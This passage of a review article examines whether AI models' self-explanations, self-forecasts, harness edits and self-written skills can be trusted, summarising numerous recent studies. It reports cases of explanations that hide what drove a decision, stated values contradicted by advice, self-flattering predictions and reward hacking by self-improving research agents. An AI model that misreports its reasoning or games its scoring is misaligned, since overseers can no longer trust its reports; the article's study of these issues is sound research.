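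The benefit varied by subject, from an average NSG of 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, although the same principle implied going straight. Unless the change was chance, the victims' sex, which is not part of the principle, must have influenced at least one of the choices. Testing only the factors a model names can miss such influences.

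Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five of their predictors guess wrong after reading it. This happened in 13–15% of cases for the two smallest models in their breakdown and 6–9% for the others. Some of these cases may be due to chance, because a model that answers inconsistently can't be predicted perfectly. By sampling two models' answers repeatedly, they estimated that the highest possible NSG was 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma-3-27B. Both models' explanations achieved only about 35%, so inconsistent answers don't account for most of the shortfall.

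### Do models know more than outsiders?

An explanation can help an observer without revealing anything private about the model. For example, a doctor who knows nothing about the model could also explain why chest pain suggests heart disease. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer.

| Model family | NSG with own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation |
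|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models' own explanations were better than the substitutes in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. The advantage is statistically clear but small, since the substitutes provided about 90% of the benefit. Predictors got roughly 30% of cases wrong without any explanation, so a model's own explanation added about one correct prediction per hundred compared with a substitute.

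Mayne and colleagues attribute the difference to privileged access, meaning that a model can use information about its internal state that an outside observer can't. For most of the model families, that information could include the private reasoning that preceded the answer. The Gemma models don't write such reasoning, and they had the smallest advantage.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simpler account that other researchers have proposed for this kind of result. Models predict each other better the more alike they are, and a model is most like itself. Mayne and colleagues took their substitute explanations only from other model families, so their experiment can't rule out this account. Using explanations from a closely related model would make the comparison stricter.

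Karvonen and colleagues tested for privileged access by training Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same 23,944 claims about how prompt edits affect Qwen's behavior. If Qwen had useful private information about itself, it should have learned to predict its own behavior better than Llama did. Qwen showed no such advantage, and neither did Llama in the reverse experiment, which used claims about Llama. The researchers note that *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2026) did find an advantage with the same two models on the narrower task of judging hints. One possibility they raise is that such an advantage takes more training to appear when the tasks are varied.

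*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) shows that an experiment can easily suggest that a model has privileged access to its own internal activity when it may have none. In earlier work, models had learned from examples to predict labels that researchers had calculated from the models' internal activity, which looked like introspection. But a simple classifier that saw only the input text predicted the labels just as well.

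Singh and colleagues also cite better evidence in favor. Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to make choices by giving randomly chosen weights to different features, and the models then reported those weights accurately. Because the weights were random, the models couldn't have worked them out from the question. The models may have been recalling stored facts about themselves instead of observing their own processing, but that difference doesn't matter to a user who only needs an accurate report.

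### Stated values and actual advice

People may also judge a model by the principles it endorses. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) compared the principles models endorsed with the advice they gave. For each personal dilemma, a model said whether a good adviser should encourage each of ten values, such as security, tradition and achievement, discourage it or stay neutral. In a separate task, the model wrote advice, either immediately or after four steps of reasoning. Another language model then identified which values the advice encouraged or discouraged.

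The table shows how well the stated values matched the advice in 500 dilemmas. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and the three labels count equally.

| Model | Immediate advice | Advice after reasoning | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 | 0.303 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 | 0.307 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.477 | 0.432 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 | 0.302 |

All four models did better than chance, so their stated values carried some information. But the agreement was far from complete, and reasoning lowered it for three of the models. GPT-4o often mentioned values such as power and achievement in its reasoning but then left them out of its advice.

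The scores probably exaggerate how often the models acted against their values, because short advice can't address ten values at once. If a model says kindness should be encouraged and then gives practical advice that doesn't mention it, the scoring counts a mismatch, even if the advice is kind.

Rakshit and colleagues then tried to close the gap for GPT-4o. Revising the reasoning before the model wrote its advice barely changed agreement, which rose from 0.432 to 0.444 after two rounds. Checking and rewriting the finished advice raised it from 0.451 to 0.577. The rewriting system detected values with the same method as the final scoring, which favors it. But human judges who didn't know which version was which preferred the rewritten advice in 65% of the comparisons that weren't ties, so the scoring method doesn't fully explain the improvement.

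### Why an informative account can still be a bad promise

The positive results from Mayne and colleagues and the largely negative ones from Blandfort and Pawar come from different tasks. In the first study, the observer knows how a model decided one case and predicts its decision in a nearly identical one. In the second study, the model estimates how often it will do something across many situations, without a decision to start from. An explanation can identify a detail that mattered in one decision even if the model can't estimate its general tendencies.

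The measures can also give high scores to unreliable predictions. Suppose an agent predicts that it will break a rule in 0%, 5% and 10% of cases in three settings, and the measured rates are 20%, 25% and 30%. The correlation is a perfect 1, and the predictions correctly show which setting needs the most supervision. But each prediction is 20 percentage points too low, including the prediction that the agent would never break the rule in the first setting.

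NSG has a similar limit because it is an average. In the example where an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 78%, a user who relies on it will still be wrong in 22% of cases, and the explanation may not show which ones.

A stated reason is therefore most useful as a suggestion for what to test, and a stated intention as a rough guide to where problems may occur. When behavior can't be measured directly, Blandfort and Pawar suggest asking the model what AI agents in general would do, which avoids much of the flattering bias, or using the measured behavior of similar models. In their experiments, the average behavior of the other models correlated with a model's own at 0.53, more than twice the correlation for the model's best predictions about itself.

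## Checking a model's forecasts of what its own changes will do

Blandfort and Pawar asked models to predict how often they would lie or give in to pressure. When an agent edits its own prompts, tools or code, its predictions are easier to check because they concern results on a fixed set of tasks. If the agent explains an edit only after the test, it can fit the explanation to the score. If it writes a forecast before the test, the score can prove the forecast wrong, and checking a series of forecasts this way shows how far to trust the next one.

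### What to record and how to score it

A useful forecast names the tasks that an edit should fix, the tasks it may break, and the range in which the new score should fall. In an invented example, an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks. Before testing an edit, it predicts that the edit will fix ten specific tasks, may break four others, and will raise the score by 3 to 7 points. The edited agent solves eight tasks it had failed, including five of the ten, but fails six it had solved, including one of the four. The score rises by 2 points, which is below the predicted range.

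Precision is the share of predictions that come true, and recall is the share of actual changes that the agent predicted:

precision = correct predictions / all predictions

recall = correct predictions / all actual changes

A task that the agent solved before the edit and fails afterwards is called a regression. In the example, the forecasts score as follows:

| Forecast | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
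| Fixes | 5/10 = 50% | 5/8 = 63% |
| Regressions | 1/4 = 25% | 1/6 = 17% |

Precision and recall need to be read together. An agent can get 100% recall by listing every task as a possible fix. If it lists only its surest guess, it may get 100% precision while missing nearly all the actual fixes.

Both numbers also need a chance baseline. Ten tasks picked at random from all 100 would average 8% precision, because eight of the 100 tasks improved, and 10% recall. But the agent can see which 40 tasks it failed, and only those can be fixed. Ten random picks from those 40 would average 20% precision and 25% recall. The second baseline is fairer, because an agent can beat the first by picking only tasks it failed, without understanding its edit.

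Interval coverage is the share of score forecasts for which the result falls inside the predicted range. The forecast in the example missed because the gain of 2 points was below the predicted range of 3 to 7. If an agent gives many ranges and says it is 80% confident in each, about 80% of the results should fall inside them. If only 50% do, the agent is overconfident. Evaluators should also report how wide the ranges are, because a range from 0 to 100 always contains the result.

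Some tasks switch between failure and success when the agent is retested without any edit, and no forecaster can predict which ones. Testing the unedited agent a second time, as a frozen control, shows how many tasks switch this way.

### Forecasting fixes and regressions

An agent's harness is the set of prompts, tools, memory and control code around its model. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 improve the harness of a coding agent that also ran on GPT-5.4. The agent worked on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of 89 tasks done by typing commands into a computer. Its only tool at the start was one for running those commands.

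In each of ten rounds, the coding agent attempted every task twice. A second agent analysed the failures, and a third edited the harness. The editing agent couldn't change the model, its settings or the scoring program. For every edit, it had to record the evidence of failure, the suspected cause, the tasks it expected to fix and the tasks at risk. The system used the next round's results to decide whether to keep the edit, and could undo it if the predicted fixes didn't appear.

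In one example, the coding agent produced the right file on an image-rendering task, checked it, and then deleted it while tidying up. In response, the editing agent added an instruction not to disturb finished work and changed the command tool to block such deletions. It predicted that these two edits would fix four tasks. Three of them, including the image task, went from failure to success, and the fourth recovered only partly.

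Other fixes were not predicted. An early edit came with 14 predicted fixes, which did not include a database-recovery task. The agent had solved that task in one of two attempts before the edit, and it solved it in both attempts in every later round, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The edit contained general advice, such as to run the same checks as the evaluator before finishing, that happened to apply to this task. A fix like this lowers the recall of the forecasts even though the edit was good.

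The table shows the average results over the nine rounds for which forecasts existed. The chance figures are from the paper.

| Forecast | Precision | Chance | Recall | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes | 33.7% | 6.5% | 51.4% | 10.6% |
| Regressions | 11.8% | 5.6% | 11.1% | 5.4% |

The agent foresaw about half of the fixes, and about a third of the fixes it predicted came true. Lin and colleagues say this is roughly five times better than chance. They describe the agent as blind to regressions, and the raw counts support this. Of its 43 regression forecasts, five came true, a precision of 11.6%. (The table gives 11.8% because it averages the rounds.) The agent missed another 40 regressions, so it foresaw five of 45, a recall of 11.1%.

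The chance figures also follow from these counts. Nine rounds of 89 tasks gave 801 results, and 45 of them (5.6%) were regressions, so random picks would be right 5.6% of the time. The agent named 43 of the 801 (5.4%), so the same number of random picks would find 5.4% of the regressions on average. That is between two and three regressions, though random picks would find five or more about 9% of the time. The regression forecasts may therefore have been no better than guessing.

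The chance baseline for fixes is too easy to beat because it draws from all 89 tasks, including those the agent had already solved. Its 6.5% precision implies about six fixes per round. If 25 tasks had room for improvement in a typical round, random picks from those 25 would be right about 23% of the time. The agent's 33.7% precision would then be about 1.5 times chance, rather than five times.

The forecasts of regressions may also look worse than they were. With only two attempts per task, a task that the agent solves half the time can go from two successes to none by chance. This probably explains some of the 40 unforeseen regressions.

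Even so, regressions may be harder to foresee than fixes. The editing agent starts from an analysis of a failure, including which tasks share the fault. Regressions occur in tasks that were going well, so the agent has no fault to study. Edits can also interfere with each other. When Lin and colleagues added parts of the final harness to the original one separately, the new memory raised the success rate by 5.6 percentage points, the new tools by 3.3 and the new control code by 2.2. These gains add up to 11.1 points, but the complete harness gained only 7.3. On the hardest tasks, the original harness with only the new memory reached 63.3%, while the complete harness reached 53.3%. Lin and colleagues suspect that several parts made the agent repeat the same final checks, which used up its time.

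The complete harness raised the success rate from 69.7% to 77.0%. The 77.0% is the best result from ten rounds on the same tasks that guided the edits, so luck probably inflates it. When Lin and colleagues moved the harness unchanged to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, the rate rose from 75.2% to 75.6%, or two more repairs, though the agent used 12% fewer tokens. The harness also improved the results of three models from other companies on Terminal-Bench 2 by 5.1 to 10.1 points. None of these comparisons measures what the forecasts contributed, which would require running the same loop without them.

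### Forecasting a score

In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) ran a loop with and without forecasts. An agent using GLM-4.7, an open model from Z.ai, had to write a program that finds short, recurring DNA patterns that certain proteins bind to. The score depended mainly on how well the patterns separated real binding sequences from decoys. In each cycle of the version with forecasts, the agent wrote a hypothesis, predicted a range for the next score, changed the program, tested it, and compared the prediction with the result.

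The loop produced a program that beat STREME, a standard tool for the task. To find out which steps were responsible, Smith removed them one at a time and ran each version ten times, with 15 tests per run. For each version, the table shows how often the result fell inside the predicted range, and the average best score after 15 tests.

| Version | Results inside the range | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 49% | 0.794 |
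| Full procedure with an enforced worksheet | 56% | 0.807 |
| Only a total score as feedback | 59% | 0.832 |
| No running notes on causes | 61% | 0.849 |
| No comparison of predictions with results | 32% | 0.854 |
| No predictions | – | 0.843 |

Coverage, the share of results that fell within the agent's predicted range, was between 32% and 61%. The agent gave no confidence level with its ranges, so there is no exact target, but a range that misses about half the time is of little use for planning. In four of the five versions, most misses were scores below the predicted range. Even when a change raised the score, the result fell outside the range at least a third of the time. The predictions didn't improve during a run, although in most versions the agent reviewed its earlier misses.

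The version without the prediction step scored about 0.05 higher, but Smith calculates that ten runs per version can reliably detect only differences of about 0.06 or more. The experiment therefore doesn't show that making predictions is harmful. That version also dropped a second step, in which the agent wrote down what was blocking its progress, so the two effects can't be separated.

The row with the worst forecasts has the highest score in the table. The comparison is small, and the gap in scores could be chance, but it does not support the idea that an agent has to predict its results well to improve them.

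Smith concludes that agents can't predict outcomes accurately from a description of the problem, a record of past predictions and a request. That goes further than his evidence, since he worked alone with one model on one narrow task. He registered the main comparisons in advance and published his later changes to the plan, so he is less likely to have picked results to suit a conclusion. He had also expected the opposite conclusion, that removing steps would not improve on the full procedure.

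### Using forecasts to revise an edit

A forecast might still be useful if the agent acts on it before the test. In *Agentic Harness Engineering* and *The Little Scientist*, the agent wrote down its prediction and then tested the edit as it stood. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Predict Before You Modify*, instead used predictions to decide which edits needed more work. Their system has a separate forecaster, a program that asks a language model what a proposed edit will do to each task. It works as follows:

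1. The agent drafts an edit to its own code.
2. The forecaster estimates the probability of each outcome on each task. It distinguishes a wrong answer from a missing one, because the two get the same score but need different repairs.
3. The system adds up these estimates and corrects the total for the forecaster's usual bias. If the predicted score is below that of the current agent, the agent sees the forecast and may revise the edit once.
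4. The system tests the edit, whatever the forecast, and stores the prediction with the result.
5. Every five rounds, the agent also rewrites the forecaster. The new forecaster replaces the old one only if it predicts the next five edits better.

Xie and colleagues compared forecasters by their Brier loss, the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower loss is better. A forecast of 80% gives a loss of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while always answering 50% gives a loss of 0.25. Unlike precision and recall, the Brier loss depends on the forecaster's confidence.

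The baseline was HyperAgents, an existing system in which an agent edits both its task-solving code and the code that produces its edits. The researchers ran each system five times for 40 rounds. For each run, they averaged the best score so far across all rounds, so finding good edits early raises the result. On programming tasks, the median was 0.306 with forecasts and 0.210 without, or 46% higher with forecasts. Forecasting and revising also use tokens, however, and with the same total number of tokens, the advantage shrank to 10.9%.

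They also tested the best agent from each run on 166 held-out programming tasks. The common starting agent solved 16.3% of them. The agents developed with forecasts gained a median of 13.3 percentage points, or 22 tasks, and those from HyperAgents gained 5.4 points, or nine tasks. This is the most persuasive result in the paper because they had not used these tasks to select edits. However, it compares complete runs, so the system with forecasts had probably used more tokens.

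A second attempt at an edit could help even without a forecast, just as plain retries help with answers. Xie and colleagues therefore compared two versions that revised every edit once. In one, the agent saw the forecast, and in the other, it was only asked to reconsider. The agent did better when it saw the forecast. Another version, which revised only the edits with poor forecasts, did best. It made a median of 27 revisions in 40 rounds, so the forecasts seem to have been good enough for deciding which edits to leave alone.

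The evidence that the forecaster improved with experience is weaker. In 28 comparisons on new edits, the rewritten forecaster had a lower Brier loss than the old one 19 times. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 9% of the time, and the comparisons come from only five runs, so they aren't fully independent. In a different test, the final forecasters had 9–24% lower losses than the original ones, but that test used edits from the first five rounds, and the final forecasters may have been written using the results of those edits.

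A forecaster developed on paper reviewing and robotics also helped when the researchers moved it to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The resulting agents correctly graded 4 more of the 100 held-out solutions than agents that started with a new forecaster, and 8 more than agents from HyperAgents. These are medians of five runs, and a difference of four solutions is small.

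Smith's findings don't flatly contradict those of Xie and colleagues, because a forecast can have a large average error and still identify the right weakness. Smith's agent predicted a single number for the whole test and never had to revise a change because of it. The forecaster in *Predict Before You Modify* predicted results on individual tasks, a program corrected the forecaster's bias, and the forecasts gave the agent something specific to reconsider.

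### Selecting by measured results

An agent can also improve without forecasting what its changes will do if something else measures its proposals and keeps the good ones. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built at the company Weco AI. The system rewrites the code of a research agent that improves other programs, such as machine-learning models or solutions to scheduling problems. Every rewritten agent gets the same amount of money to spend on each task, so it can't score higher just by using more computation.

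The research agent sees one score while it works, but the system grades it on private data hidden from it. The system keeps a rewrite only if its grade beats the best so far. In an eight-day run, the system tested 99 rewrites and kept seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749.

The count of seven is weak evidence by itself. Chen and colleagues' calculation implies that 99 useless rewrites should set about four new records through noise alone, and two further runs kept only two and four rewrites. The timing is more encouraging, because lucky records become rarer as the best score rises. Noise should produce about one record after the thirtieth rewrite, and the main run had four.

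Much better evidence comes from four benchmarks that were not used in the selection. The final agent did better than the original on all four and matched or beat the engineers' agent. One benchmark required improving a physics-based weather model, a task unlike any in the selection. Two of the selected agents found nearly the same improvement in all three attempts, while the original and the engineers' agent came close in one attempt at most. The gains were uneven, though, and an agent from the middle of the run beat the final one on two of the benchmarks.

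The rate of reward hacking, in which an agent exploits flaws in the scoring, fell from 55% to 32% during the run on a separate group of programming tasks. The engineers' agent had a rate of 39%. Srikanth and colleagues had not selected for lower rates of reward hacking, and selection could have favoured agents that did it.

The word "recursive" in the title could mislead, because the engineers' agent proposed all the rewrites in the main run. Those rewrites improved a research agent, but the agent proposing them stayed the same. When the researchers let one of the improved agents propose rewrites, it also found improvements, but they couldn't tell whether it was better at this than the engineers' agent.

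Selecting programs by test score is only as reliable as the test. In one of Smith's runs, the score on the small test used for selection kept rising, while the score on a larger held-out set of DNA data rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699. This can happen without repeated revision. Among the independent programs that Smith's model wrote in a single attempt, one of the top scorers on the small test also did badly on the larger set, so picking the top scorer from a bigger pool could make the choice worse.

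*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) describes a stricter procedure in theoretical terms. It has three conditions, and a single high score on a familiar benchmark meets none of them. Developers must limit the probability of a false selection over the whole series of changes, compare the old and new versions on fresh tasks each time, and allow for differences between the test and real use.

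### Good proposers and good forecasters

An agent that proposes 100 edits and expects all of them to help is a poor forecaster if only seven do. It can still be a valuable proposer, because a reliable test will find the seven. Conversely, an agent that makes only useless edits and correctly predicts that each will fail is a perfect forecaster but never improves.

A developer with a cheap and reliable test therefore doesn't need the agent's forecasts to be accurate, but the test has to cover every task. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, rerunning only the tasks that the agent listed as fixed or at risk would have cost less but missed 40 of the 45 regressions.

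Forecasts matter more when tests are slow, expensive or impossible to undo. Research ideas, for example, can take weeks to try out. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas about language models, some written by experts and others by a language model. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours and wrote a short paper. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

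Reviewers who saw only the written proposals had rated the model's ideas higher than the experts'. Once the projects were finished, ratings of the model's ideas fell significantly more than those of the experts' ideas on novelty, excitement and effectiveness. The model's advantage disappeared, and the experts' ideas scored higher on many measures.

Because the ratings came from people, this experiment measures how well experienced readers can judge a proposal before anyone has tried it, not how well a model forecasts its own success. Anyone who reads an agent's plan for improving itself is in the same position as those readers. The sample was small and came from a single field, but the readers were specialists in that field and still overrated the model's proposals.

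## Testing lessons and skills that agents write for themselves

An agent can also change how it works by writing down what it learned from a task. The simplest such record is a lesson, a short note that a program stores and adds to the agent's prompt in later sessions. A skill is a folder of instructions for one kind of task, often with scripts and reference documents. At the start of a session, the agent sees only each skill's name and description, and it opens the instructions if the skill seems relevant.

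A lesson can be correct without improving later performance. After getting the arrival time wrong in the train example, an agent might write, "Convert journey times to hours and minutes first." This is sound advice, but reading it in later sessions won't help if the agent would have converted the times anyway.

Evaluators test whether a file of lessons or skills helps by giving the same tasks to fresh agents with no file, a self-written file or a human-written file. Comparing the first two conditions shows whether the agent's own file helps, while the third shows whether a good file could have helped at all.

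### No skill, self-written skill, human-written skill

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison on 87 professional tasks, such as estimating flood risk from river records. A program marks each result pass or fail. People wrote the human skills independently of the benchmark, as advice for a class of problems rather than for one task.

For the self-written condition, the researchers ran two separate sessions per task. In the first, an agent could read the task and inspect its files, but it was told to write skills and not to solve the task. It had a general guide to writing skills but no human-written skill for the task. In the second, a new agent attempted the task with only the files from the first session. It couldn't see the first agent's reasoning, and the benchmark keeps the reference solution and scoring tests hidden. The skills therefore came from the model's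 general knowledge and a look at the task, not from trying it.

| Agent | No skill | Self-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Self-written skills lowered the pass rate by 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points, while human-written ones raised it by 18.2 to 24.8. The gain from human-written skills is somewhat inflated, because the researchers rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. A few runs are missing from the self-written condition. If all of them counted as failures, they would explain about 1 point of the drop for the first two agents and 3 points for Gemini.

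Li and colleagues then read 12 runs, most of them chosen because the conditions had given very different results. With Codex and Gemini, the second agent usually didn't open or mention the skills. That explains why the skills didn't help, but not why a score fell by 11 points. Either some other difference between the sets of runs contributed, or the agents read the files more often in the runs that nobody audited.

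When agents did use the skills, they sometimes copied their mistakes. One skill for calculating the mass of a scanned object stated emphatically that the measurements were in millimetres. The second agent ran the skill's script without questioning this, and its answer was wrong by a factor of 1,000. The human-written skill included a warning against this assumption. However, the benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept millimetres too, so the task was probably ambiguous.

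Claude Code had a further problem because both of its sessions shared one workspace. On one task, writing the skill used up the run before the second agent had produced anything. On another task, to stop a web page's layout from jumping, the self-written skill succeeded where the human-written one failed because it named the page's faulty components and the elements that the tests check. A skill that gives the answers for one page in this way would be little help with another.

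The comparison therefore measures the whole procedure, including whether the second agent finds the file, and not just the quality of the advice. It is good evidence against deploying a skill written by an agent without testing it first, but weaker evidence that the advice itself was harmful.

### Instructions without tested tools

*FinSkillBench* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026) tested nine models on investment tasks scored from 0 to 1. In about 98% of cases, agents opened the skills they had written for themselves, but their scores barely improved. The table leaves out one model that failed every task.

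| Type of task | No skill | Self-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio construction | 0.307 | 0.301 | 0.585 |
| Risk management | 0.269 | 0.303 | 0.486 |
| Analysis of company accounts | 0.458 | 0.454 | 0.512 |
| All | 0.366 | 0.371 | 0.528 |

Bek and colleagues distinguish a written procedure from a skill with tested scripts and precise guidance on getting the data. To build a portfolio from 30 stocks, for example, an agent needs a table of 900 numbers that describe how the prices move together. Models often change some digits when they copy so many numbers, and this changes the best portfolio. An agent may know the right formula and describe it well but still make these errors. The human-written skill includes a script that takes the numbers directly from the task data. On the simplest portfolio problems, it raised the score from 0.247 to 0.719, while the score with self-written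 skills was 0.236.

The agents without skills also lacked the financial tools, so the gain from human-written skills combines the effects of advice and software. Each agent wrote and used its skill within a single session, before it had received any score, so the experiment is closer to a test of planning than of learning from experience. This planning doubled median token use from about 20,000 to 40,000 per task.

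### Lessons from bad luck

A lesson written after seeing a result draws on new information, but the result may be due to chance. Suppose one tool has worked in 270 of its last 300 runs and another in 180 of 300. If the first tool now fails once, its success rate drops from 90.0% to 89.7%, which is still far above the other tool's 60%, so an agent would be wrong to write the lesson "switch to the other tool after an error."

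In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested this in 256 invented situations of this kind with 11 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each model read a run scripted so that an agent picked either the better or the worse tool and then either succeeded or failed. The model then wrote a lesson using the instructions of ReasoningBank, the note-taking method that Ye and colleagues also tested. A fresh session of the same model saw both tools' full records, the last result and one note, and chose a tool for the next run. The table covers the cases in which the scripted agent had picked the better tool.

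| Last result | Note in memory | Chose the worse tool next |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | Lesson written after the failure | 11.6% |
| Failure | Lesson written after a success | 0.4% |
| Failure | Irrelevant fact | 0.4% |
| Success | Lesson written after the failure | 0.2% |

The failure or the lesson alone hardly affected the models' choice of tool. Together they led the models to abandon the better tool in about one run in nine, even though the records in front of them showed that it was better.

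Whether this was a mistake depends on the information the models had. In half of the situations, the records included a note that failures were independent one-off events, and the lesson raised the rate of bad choices by only 4.2 percentage points. In the other half, the records had no such note, and the increase was 18.1 points. Without the note, it was reasonable to suspect that a tool that had just failed was still broken.

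Six of the 11 models clearly carried bad luck into the next decision, while the effect was small for the other five, all from Anthropic and OpenAI. The evidence is less conclusive for good luck, when the worse tool happened to succeed. On average in these cases, a lesson changed the last result's influence on the next choice hardly more than an irrelevant fact did. Nakayashiki warns that this doesn't show that such lessons are harmless, and Ye and colleagues saw an agent keep reusing a lucky guess that it had saved as a strategy.

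Two changes to the writing instructions reduced the rate of bad choices after a failure. The first asked the model to judge whether the decision had been sound given what was known beforehand, and lowered the rate from 11.6% to 7.5%. The second change used the same instructions after successes and failures and allowed the model to say that nothing needed to change. It lowered the rate to 3.1%. Nakayashiki tested these changes only where the failure was uninformative. When a tool has broken for good, an instruction that discourages change might delay a necessary switch.

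The experiment has unusually strong safeguards against selective reporting, because Nakayashiki published the design and analysis code before running it. But it covers only one choice between two tools, and no agent carried out the tasks, so the 11.6% is not an estimate of how often real agents learn the wrong lesson.

### Lessons about the wrong task

A lesson can also misstate what happened. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) examined old records of Reflexion agents that used GPT-3.5 in ALFWorld, a simulated household controlled by typed commands. In 16 of the 50 tasks that needed at least one reflection on a failed attempt, the agent kept writing nearly the same reflection. None of the 121 reflections on these tasks named the right object. In one task, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine, but all 14 reflections were about a tomato and a microwave. The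 agent had received the correct task description before every attempt.

To see whether the reflections did harm, Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 tasks without them. The agent solved two tasks on the first attempt, which had originally taken it seven and eight attempts. It did not solve any of the other 14 in the ten attempts allowed.

The paper contradicts itself on how well the agent did with its reflections. According to the summary line of its results table, the agent solved none of the 16 tasks, but the same table lists how many attempts each task originally took, and 12 of those numbers are below ten. If the list is right, the agent solved far more of these tasks with the false reflections than without any. It would also be odd for the agent to solve so many tasks when every reflection named the wrong object. The analysis may have matched some reflections to the wrong tasks, so the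 figure of zero out of 121 needs checking before anyone relies on it.

In an attempted remedy, a program extracted the failed commands from the log and gave them to the agent, so the agent no longer had to work out what had gone wrong. The share of reflections that named the right object rose to 86%, though the new prompt also restated the task and asked for exact names. The agent solved three of the 16 tasks, one more than without any reflections. A newer model, GPT-4o-mini, named the right object every time and solved two tasks. Accurate reflections are therefore not enough if the agent can't act on them.

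### Testing and revising a skill

The best results for self-written skills come from systems that try each draft out. Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, published in October, describe a loop in which one agent, the optimizer, repeatedly revises a skill for other agents:

1. Fresh agents attempt practice tasks with the current skill. The optimizer reads their logs to find out what went wrong.
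2. The optimizer drafts one or two new versions. For each, it records the evidence, the change, the expected effect and a result that would prove it wrong, much like the recorded forecasts for harness edits.
3. Fresh agents try the new versions, and the system records their scores and whether they opened the skill. Nobody tells them to open it.
4. A reviewer that can't see the optimizer's reasoning rejects versions that change nothing of substance, that agents never open or that are unusable.
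5. The optimizer chooses among the accepted versions and either continues or stops. It can write at most four drafts per skill.

One task was to export the parts of a 3D scene as separate files. The first practice run exported all 60 individual pieces correctly but put some of the combined parts in the wrong place. The optimizer worked out from the log that the agent had assigned pieces to the wrong groups and ignored the position of the larger parts those pieces belonged to. It added rules to the skill to prevent both errors, along with a script that applies them. Agents failed all five scored attempts with the initial skill and passed all five with the revised one.

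The instructions the optimizer follows are themselves a skill, and Tao and colleagues also used the loop to improve them. The table shows their results on 83 tasks alongside those of an earlier system, *SkillEvolver* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which used another model on the same tasks.

| Skill | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 45.5% |
| Self-written, untested | 32.0% | 42.9% |
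| Written with Anthropic's skill-creator | 33.9% | 48.0% |
| Human-written | 43.6% | 56.4% |
| SkillEvolver, one round | 48.2% | – |
| SkillEvolver, two rounds | 56.9% | 54.5% |
| Skill∞, original optimizer | – | 55.9% |
| Skill∞, improved optimizer | – | 60.7% |

Most of the gain came from the original loop, which scored 13 points higher than untested self-written skills. Improving the optimizer added 4.8 points, or about four tasks out of 83. The paper emphasizes recursive self-improvement, but this difference is fairly small, and the researchers describe only one improved optimizer. SkillEvolver scored 13 points higher than human-written skills with Claude but 2 points lower with GPT-6 Luna, so a ranking based on a 4.8-point difference may also change with the model.

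### Were the scored tasks new?

*Skill∞* took its practice tasks from SkillEvolver's dataset, which contains two variants of each task, one for practice and one for scoring. The variants require the same kind of work but differ in details such as the data format or the bug to fix, so a skill can't pass just by containing the practice answers. But the scores measure how well a skill works on another case of the same task, not on a new type of task.

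The comparison with human-written skills is less fair than it looks because the optimizer could read the tests and reference solutions of the practice tasks, which is very strong external feedback. The human authors wrote their skills independently of the benchmark and had no comparable feedback. A person who had studied a close variant of each task, with its solution, might also have written a better skill.

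The 3D-scene task is in the scored set, but it also appears to have been used to improve the optimizer. One task can change the overall score by at most 1.2 points. The paper doesn't report how many other tasks were used for both.

A more serious uncertainty is how the optimizer chose between drafts. It was instructed to compare their scores on a "validation" set, but *SkillEvolver* doesn't explain whether this set was separate from the 83 variants used for the final results. The paper also uses the word "validation" for those variants. If the sets were the same, the optimizer picked drafts by their performance on the final test, and 60.7% is too high. Tao and colleagues could settle this by publishing the list of tasks used at each stage.

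### Which steps make a lesson useful

Testing a skill against a real score seems to matter most. In the *SkillEvolver* experiment, the version of skill-creator that scored 33.9% had the same practice tasks as SkillEvolver, but it designed and graded its own tests. SkillEvolver ran four agents on the practice task, each with a different strategy, and used the task's own scores to compare successes with failures. It reached 48.2% after one round. The two systems differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that tests an agent invents are a poor substitute for the task's real ones.

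Comparing several attempts also helps somewhat to avoid drawing lessons from bad luck. If three of four agents succeed with the same method and one fails, the failure is less likely to become a rule. Four attempts is still a small sample when the outcome is partly random.

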